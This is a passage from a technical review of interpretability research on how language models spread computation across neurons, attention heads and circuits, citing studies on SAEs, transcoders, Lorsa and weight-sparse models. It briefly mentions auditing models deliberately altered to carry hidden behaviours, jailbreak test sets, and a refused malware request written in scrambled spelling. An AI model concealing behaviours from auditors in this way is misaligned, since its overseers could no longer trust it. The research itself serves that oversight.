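The 90% figure also depends on which activations count. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text. It fires 50 times at strength 10 for the *Titanic*, 150 times at strength 2 for other voyages and 800 times at strength 0.25 for assorted other things. The *Titanic* then accounts for every activation above strength 5, half of the total activation and only 5% of the times the neuron fires. One could reasonably say this neuron has one job, two related jobs or no clear job.

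Cammarata acknowledges this and attaches little importance to any single score. His own *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. In small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

Learned features have the same problem. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was far purer when strongly active than across all its activations, so a fair comparison has to use the same cut-off for neurons and features. According to 高, Cammarata found that SAE features respond to a several times broader range of things than neurons do. If that holds across different kinds of SAE, it removes one of the main reasons for training them on MLP layers.

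Physiologists had much the same difficulty with concept cells, such as the Jennifer Aniston cell, which also fired for her co-star. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Physiologists could test a cell with only about a hundred pictures, whereas interpretability researchers can search billions of words. They still can't tell from this whether Trump and the hats are one concept or two, but they can check whether the model uses the neuron in the same way in both cases.

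Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped the cases that worked alike into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

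They also tested whether the weak activations matter. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's small MLPs, called experts. In the experts chosen for each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, for instance, the model would now give the correct next token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction.

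That is a small average increase in loss, but an average can hide a serious failure. If the loss tripled on one text in a thousand and stayed the same everywhere else, the overall loss would rise by only about 0.2%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of texts is therefore crucial, and calls for tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. These tests make sense because people worried about safety mostly want to understand a model when it does something unusual.

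Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a language model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely has anything to do with what activates a particular neuron. If a neuron responded only to mentions of Colorado, for example, the description "mentions an American state" would probably do well too.

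In a harder test, the researchers used the description to predict the neuron's activity token by token. They then switched the neuron off, put the predicted activity in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Where the neuron fires strongly, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The language model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both results are hard to explain if the descriptions are just stories that people find plausible, though the evidence is weaker for weak activations.

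### More neurons in bigger models

All of those measurements came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

In all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, which have no separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

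| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even for Goodfire's own model, the share of neurons needed depends on which ones are counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept in use from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking the shared and routed experts' neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

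The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and the router may already have sorted the tokens by topic. In two other models, the researchers sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

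The post's title is stronger than its findings. The researchers measured how many neurons a model needs, not whether each neuron has a clear job, which is what Cammarata mostly means by "clean". They plan a labelling study to test his 90% estimate. Even if every neuron had a clear job, a model could still use too many at once for anyone to follow.

That is a problem for studying neurons. For each token, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features. The figures come from different models and different places in the network, and the SAEs left much of the activity unexplained, so the true gap may be much smaller. But if a dictionary is meant to give a short description of what a model is doing, readable neurons do not make it redundant.

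Arora and Wu's 200 neurons are compatible with these much larger numbers. They looked only for the neurons that make the model prefer one form of a verb to another, and kept the rest at their average activity. The later studies set neurons to zero and measured how many the model needs to predict the next token, which also involves topic, grammar and style. Someone investigating one behaviour may never have to examine most of the 286,000.

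### What a neuron writes

Most researchers label a neuron by collecting texts that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had until then relied mainly on learned features.

The best example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. Its inputs make it look like a textbook polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs missed this.

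To interpret the vectors that neurons output, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced earlier in 2026. The J-lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's output, averaged over many positions in text. This shows which words a vector makes more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

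This is a good test of superposition in neurons. A pole always adds the same vector, so if that vector contained parts of two unrelated features, the neuron would add both every time. But the lens can detect only mixtures that can be expressed in words. A vector made of small pieces of twenty features might look like noise and never count as a mixture. The lens is also noisy, and a later version from the same programme discards some of the text positions that make it unreliable.

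Whether the "John" neuron has one job depends on what a researcher wants from it. A researcher can use it to explain why the model wrote "John", but not to reliably detect discussions of password cracking, because it also fires for the Bible.

This may partly explain why neurons did better at some practical tasks than at others in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). None of the tasks required training a dictionary first. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

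Shone and Dunlap also looked at facts, and they usually had to change many neurons before a model got one wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed over many neurons even when each of them is readable. Even if neurons were as clear all along as Cammarata thinks, researchers would still have needed to work out how so many of them combine.

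### Where the compression might be

If most neurons have one job, it is less obvious how a model can represent so many things. It might combine readable neurons, much as the eight-neuron code in Olah's example represents sixteen coloured shapes. Or the superposition might be somewhere else. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

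The residual stream needs superposition much more than neurons do, because it has to carry the output of every layer in relatively few dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. These arguments apply to models that are using most of their capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

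Some of the evidence comes from parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts, most of which should be unnecessary for any given input. Goodfire researchers applied one version, called VPD, to a language model and found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs were computing many more features than they have neurons, one would expect more active parts than neurons.

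The count is some evidence against superposition in the MLPs, but the method could have merged several of the network's real parts into one or missed rare ones, as SAEs do. Even if a layer has fewer parts than neurons, each part could still be spread over several neurons, so the count doesn't show that single neurons are the right units.

Other researchers still start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, as Turner, Wu and Batson did in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). The problem they studied would remain even if that view were wrong. Suppose one neuron writes the vector **w** to the stream and a later neuron reads from it with the vector **r**. The strength of their connection is **r** · **w**. Because the stream has too few dimensions to keep all these vectors perpendicular, many unrelated neurons will have nonzero connections.

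In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/64. One such accidental connection hardly matters. But if 10,000 unrelated neurons were equally active, with random signs, their accidental effects on a later neuron would typically add up to about 100/64, or 1.6 times the effect of one neuron whose output perfectly matched the later neuron's input. Training presumably arranges the directions better than chance would, but a researcher who looks only at the weights still can't easily tell which connections the model uses. Anthropic's researchers found that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

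If Linsefors is right, researchers could label the neurons directly but would still have to run the model to find out which connections matter. They may also need learned features to describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. Attention heads have no neurons either, so even a complete catalogue of readable neurons would leave out how a model moves information from one token to another.

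## Is attention spread across many heads?

Attention heads are the obvious units for describing how a model moves information between tokens. Like neurons, they are part of the architecture, but there are far fewer of them (144 in GPT-2 Small). Most heads seem to have several functions, so giving each head one label would probably not cover everything the model does between tokens. Researchers disagree about whether a single function can also be spread over several heads.

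### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two circuits. The output-value (OV) circuit, *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ, determines what the head copies, and the query-key (QK) circuit determines where it attends. In the QK circuit, one matrix, *Q*, turns the vector at the current position *i* into a query, and another, *K*, turns the vector at each available position *j* into a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

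*s*ᵢⱼ = (*Qx*ᵢ) · (*Kx*ⱼ)

A function called the softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is useful. Many heads attend to the first token of the text, which usually carries little information.

The best-understood heads are induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and the word *Aunt* comes up again later, the model should predict *Sally*. Elhage and colleagues worked out how very small models do this with two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it, so it adds the information "the previous token was *Aunt*" to the stream at *Sally*. At the second *Aunt*, the later head's query matches keys that carry this information,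 so the head attends to *Sally* and its OV circuit makes *Sally* more likely as the next token.

Neither head could do this without the other, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. But we can state each head's job in a sentence, so the function is easy to divide into parts.

### How two heads can share a function

In other cases the division might be much less clear. Suppose that two heads in the same layer attend to three tokens as follows:

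| | Token A | Token B | Start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 minus head 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The model can subtract one pattern from the other through the heads' OV circuits. If head 1 copies some property, such as whether a token is a name, and head 2 copies the same property with the opposite sign, the contributions from B cancel. This leaves half of A's value minus half of the start token's value, and the second term is close to zero if the start token carries almost no information. Together the heads copy from A alone, although both attend to B.

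The same two heads can together produce a different attention pattern for another property. If head 2 copies that property with a strength of 1.2 and head 1 with a strength of −0.2, the combined weights are 0 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.6 on the start token. A researcher who looked at either head alone would see a vague mixture of both functions.

In attention superposition, one attentional function is spread over several heads, and each head takes part in many functions. With only two functions and two heads, one could undo the mixing exactly by recombining the heads. Superposition in the stricter sense requires more functions than heads, just as superposition in neurons requires more features than neurons.

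Researchers first looked for attention spread across heads in toy models trained on *skip-trigrams*, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues give the examples "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When a head attends from *in* or *at* back to *keep*, its OV circuit receives only the vector at *keep*. The head can make *mind* and *bay* more likely, but it will do so after both *in* and *at*, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

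Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes small one-layer transformers trained on more of these incompatible patterns than they had attention heads. Each pattern was spread over at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as superposition.

Two months later they were less sure. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can learn many such patterns without error. Suppose 4 should follow 1, and 5 should follow 2, if a 0 appears earlier in the text. The first head ignores the 0, attends to the current token, and always predicts 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. The second head attends to the 0 if there is one and adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added. Together, the heads therefore make these predictions only when there is an earlier 0.

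This is a conditional built from two parts, each with a clear role, and adding more patterns does not require more heads. The trained models were less tidy and divided the patterns between the heads. Still, the example shows that a function can, like induction, need several heads without being in superposition.

A toy model in Anthropic's January 2024 update more closely resembles superposition among neurons. The researchers invented five attentional functions, each with its own attention pattern and OV weights, and trained a model to represent them with two heads. The model arranged the five functions in a regular geometric shape, much like the features in the 2022 toy models, but only when the OV weights were sparse. However, the researchers gave the model the five attention patterns, so it only had to learn how to mix them. A head in a language model has to produce any such mixture from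 its own queries and keys, so the experiment does not show that real heads can do the same.

### Looking for shared functions in language models

There is good evidence that single heads have many functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) describes SAEs trained on what attention layers add to the residual stream. The researchers used them to study every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. This meets only half of the definition, however, because heads with many functions need not share any of them.

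Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested the other half on an 18-layer model in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025). They used a multitoken transcoder, a sparse dictionary for attention layers. Each of its 100,000 features detects some property at one token, moves it to another and writes a fixed vector there. The feature moves it using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and the weights can be negative, as in the example with two heads.

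Many of these features were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. Others compared two tokens by giving the current one a positive weight and the previous one a negative weight. The induction features relied mostly on heads already known to be induction heads.

The researchers then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token as the original dictionary. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

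A dictionary with fewer options was bound to do somewhat worse, so the evidence for attention superposition is the size of the gap. But redundant heads could also produce a gap this large. If a model has several induction heads that do nearly the same job, a feature that combines them will reconstruct their total output better than a feature tied to one of them. The function would be spread over several heads, but each head would still be interpretable by itself. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, which seems about right.

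They also looked for functions that extend across layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors (the information the heads read, *W*ᵥ*x*) in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, at the same error. This is roughly what we would expect if most features appeared in both layers, since the joint SAE would count each of them once instead of twice. But what one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so heads in layers 4 and 10 could read the same property for different purposes. The result is therefore better evidence that the layers share information than that they share functions.

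Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat this work like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not a mature paper. They had earlier made a more ambitious attempt to replace a whole attention layer with many simpler heads, but ran into training problems they could not solve.

A similar idea had more success in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a replacement layer called Lorsa to produce the same output as a model's attention layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 small heads per layer in place of the original 32, and 128 of them are active for each token. Each small head can write in only one direction, so a single number describes its activity.

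Some of these heads take part in arithmetic. When the model reads "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. We can describe what each head responds to, but the three together represent the number, as Georgopoulos's motor cortex cells together represent a movement.

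About 25% of Lorsa's heads correspond to functions spread over several of the original heads, by He and colleagues' count. One of these Lorsa heads predicts *you* by induction, and two original heads in the same layer of Pythia 160M contribute to it almost equally. Both are induction heads, so this too could be duplication. If the count is right, most functions are still located mainly in one head, which supports localization more than the term "attention superposition" suggests.

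A language model could explain Lorsa's heads about as well as it could explain SAE features, but the heads are not fully separate units because groups of 64 or 128 share the same QK weights. Most of the heads were also never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this inactivity to the random starting weights. Attention outputs occupy only some of the available dimensions, and starting Lorsa's heads within those dimensions sharply reduced the number of unused parameters.

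*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of a function spread over heads. It uses VPD, the method for splitting weights into simple parts, to study three attention behaviours in one layer of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the first, tokens attend to the tokens just before them. One head does this most strongly, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several others do it to some extent.

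A single pair of parts, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, was responsible in all of these heads. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Removing the pair's contribution to the scores eliminated this attention in every head that had much of it. But the heads' OV circuits mostly read different information from the residual stream, so the function may be spread across heads because one head can't carry everything the model needs from the previous token.

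A second behaviour, attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, was also spread over most of the heads. The third, which links verbs such as *is* to an earlier *it* or *there*, came mainly from one head, with a smaller contribution from another. So even within one layer of one small model, some functions are much more localized than others.

### Explaining an attention score

Most of these methods take the attention patterns as given and describe what moves along them. To explain why a head attends to a particular token, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down the attention score itself. An SAE describes the stream at the current position as a sum of feature directions **d**ₐ with strengths *f*ₐ, and the stream at the other position as a sum of directions **d**ᵦ with strengths *g*ᵦ. Because both matrices are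 linear, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features:

*s* = Σₐ Σᵦ *f*ₐ*g*ᵦ (*Q***d**ₐ) · (*K***d**ᵦ) + terms for constants and for the SAE's errors

Researchers can list the largest terms, read the feature labels, and calculate how much each head contributes to one feature's influence on another.

Kamath and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Earlier methods could show only that the model copied the letter B from the correct option. The new method showed that a feature for "correct answer" was active at that option, and that some heads attend to it more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. To check this, they weakened the feature at the correct option and added it to another option. They could not fully trace how the model had recognised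 the correct answer, because the SAE's errors hid the relevant steps.

In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour to *banana* when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question. Some of the same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Changing the colour features that these heads received switched the answer from yes to no, and scaling the output of just one head also reversed it.

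That result shows that one head can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the model normally depends on one head. In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers had to change the features received by 3% to 10% of the model's heads before it stopped predicting *Sally*. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending.

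### What heads do outside the test

The labels on the heads in these examples describe what each head did on a particular prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) studies what some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across ordinary text. It introduces a tool that shows where a head attends in many passages, and combines it with the method for breaking down scores.

Some familiar heads are more general than their usual description. One induction head attends from *gleam*, at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after *dream*. It matches the vowel sound instead of the word, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or match *aunt* with *uncle*.

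A second head was already known from Anthropic's study of line breaking, where it helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also attends between the two tokens of a long word, such as *interpret* and *ability*, and between the two tokens of a year, such as *1* and *776*. The head's queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters, so the behaviours appear to be distinct. The label "years" was also too broad, because the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years.

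Someone who had tested this head only on line breaking could not have discovered this. Every passage would have contained line breaks, the head would have attended to them, and switching it off might well have harmed the model's performance. These results would be correct, but they would not show that line breaking is the head's only function. Neurologists faced the same difficulty when they named a brain area after the first ability that patients lost.

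A narrow task can also make a head look more specialised than it is. Multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text, and none were among the passages that most activated the head that selects answers to them. In those passages, the head seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content point in nearly perpendicular directions in the stream, but the head's key weights map them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single general function, but they had checked only a handful of examples and could not describe the function precisely enough to test their description on new text.

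A third head seemed to attend from a place to things that do not belong with it. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This result would normally count as a successful explanation, but many of the head's activations in ordinary text did not clearly fit it.

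In one puzzling passage about Zambia, the head attended from *Ivory*, in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, *a*. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian organisation to that word. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The example therefore fit the rule, though this wasn't clear from the words alone. The researchers still think they have explained only part of what the head does with places.

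Luger and colleagues also point out that a head can have several functions without superposition. A neuron always writes the same vector, so later layers must use other neurons' outputs to determine which of its meanings applies. A head can write in many directions, often 64 or 128, and can use different ones for line breaks and for years. Later layers can then distinguish the functions from that head's output alone. The finding that 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads have several roles is therefore weaker evidence of superposition than the same figure would be for neurons.

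Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are in superposition across heads, but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *HeadVis*, had said they were more confident that attention superposition exists. The two statements are compatible because Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard. They want a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The example that Braun and colleagues published the day after *HeadVis* does not obviously meet that standard, since several of its heads can be recognised individually as attending to recent tokens.

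### Why models attend where they do

Breaking down a score explains only part of a head's attention, because the softmax makes positions compete. If one token scores 2 and its only rival scores 1, the first token gets 73% of the attention. If the rival scores 5 instead, the first token gets 5%, even though the features behind its own score haven't changed. A head that scores names higher than pronouns could attend to a name if there is one and to a pronoun otherwise. A researcher who examined only the pronoun's score would miss this rule. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all the rivals, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

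Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the rules directly by training pairs of query and key features to reproduce the attention patterns. However many features they allowed, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features. The reproduced patterns were still not accurate enough. They suspected the method was too restrictive because each feature could compare the two positions along only one dimension.

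He and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with Lorsa, whose heads each write in one direction. Its performance dropped when they reduced the number of dimensions used for queries and keys. An induction head, for instance, has to match any of thousands of possible tokens with its earlier occurrence, which a single dimension can hardly do. Luger and colleagues hope that most attentional functions need only two to six dimensions, since researchers have interpreted objects of that size before. Some functions may need nearly all of a head's dimensions, and even if researchers found the right unit for those, they would still have to describe what it computes.

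## How many parts does one behaviour need?

Researchers can pick a behaviour and look for the parts of the model that produce it, instead of asking what one head or neuron does. The number of parts roughly measures how distributed the behaviour is. Published counts range from about a dozen to several thousand. The behaviours differ, but so do the things researchers count and the ways the models learned.

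### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made the best-known early count of the parts one behaviour needs. They gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about two people, such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and then "John gave a drink to". The model should complete this with the indirect object, *Mary*, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. To identify the indirect object in these sentences, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

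The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nine heads detect that *John* has occurred before. Four pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers three "name movers" away from *John*. The name movers attend to *Mary* and copy the name to the output. Two more heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident, and the last eight are backups that matter mainly when the name movers are switched off.

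When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two got worse by similar amounts. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than the model, with a gap of up to 87% of the original preference. So the 26 heads can do most of the task, but the model has other ways of doing it.

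The count also excludes the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left them all active, and the model fails at the task without the ones after the first layer.

### Tracing one answer

To include the MLPs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits out of learned features. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contributed to one output on one prompt. It has five steps:

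1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and keep its attention patterns fixed. Where the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back as an "error node".
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
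4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group features with similar roles, then suppress or strengthen those features in the original model to see whether the predicted changes follow.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the third step simple. If feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ, it contributes *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ to feature *t*, where *w*ₛₜ is constant for that prompt, and the total input to *t* is the sum of these contributions. But the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did.

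*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word *capital* activates features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote *Austin*. The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

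When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas", which is good evidence for the intermediate step.

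Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on an 18-layer research model. When they replaced the MLPs with transcoder features, without error nodes to correct them, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. In unpruned graphs, features and input tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt without passing through an error node.

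Error nodes contribute to later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. The method failed on the kind of unusual prompt that safety researchers most want to explain.

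Other groups have since applied the method to open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They reproduced many of the original findings, according to a review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

### Many partial rules

Arithmetic looks more distributed than the Dallas example, which has a main route that a person can follow. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that a few attention heads in Llama 3 8B bring the numbers and the operator together at the last token, and the MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

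Each of these neurons does only part of the calculation. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. A second rule that favoured numbers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could narrow the choice to 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one simple rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those that fitted the rule.

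Ameisen and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the answer was around 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

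Part of this spread is unavoidable. Suppose a single feature takes a contribution from each number and fires if the total is high enough. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is its total input for *x* + *y*, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, at least one total on the right must also be high enough, so it will fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. No such feature can recognise sums of 5 in one step. The model needs intermediate parts, such as a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", for much the same reason that Rigotti's monkeys needed cells with mixed selectivity.

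Recalling a fact can also involve parallel paths. The 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with *basketball*. One path starts from the words *plays* and *sport* and makes all sports more likely. Another starts from Jordan's name and favours basketball over football. Suppressing either path greatly reduced the model's preference for *basketball* but had much less effect on the other path.

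### Would a different model need fewer parts?

If a task requires a certain number of parts, any model that can do it should need at least that many. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far training can reduce that number. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that was still accurate enough.

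The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. Deleting only the circuits severely harmed performance on the 20 tasks.

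Another circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method with more parts.

These results suggest that much of the spread of a behaviour across parts in ordinary models comes from training rather than the task. Dense models may distribute their work for efficiency, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to reach the same ability. Even in the sparse models, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread across several nodes, especially in harder tasks.

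Comparing one model before and after extra training avoids some of the differences between separately trained models. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 with a penalty on links between tokens, while keeping its loss close to the original. Only 0.22% of the possible attention links stayed active. They needed 61 attention heads before the extra training, and 9 after it, to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer when copying a string of letters. The reduction was smaller on several other tasks in GPT-2 and a larger model, where the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads.

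Copying therefore does not require 61 heads. But this doesn't show that the original GPT-2 used only nine, because the extra training may have changed how the model copies. Someone who wants to understand an existing model still has to study the circuit it has.

Removing weights also doesn't always simplify a computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares image-recognising transformers before and after pruning. The pruned models' circuits contained fewer weights only because the models had fewer overall, and the circuits used at least as large a share of the remaining weights. Even sparse models are only partly readable. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an automated method found explanations that held across the training text for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in dense ones.

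### What counts as a part, and when to stop

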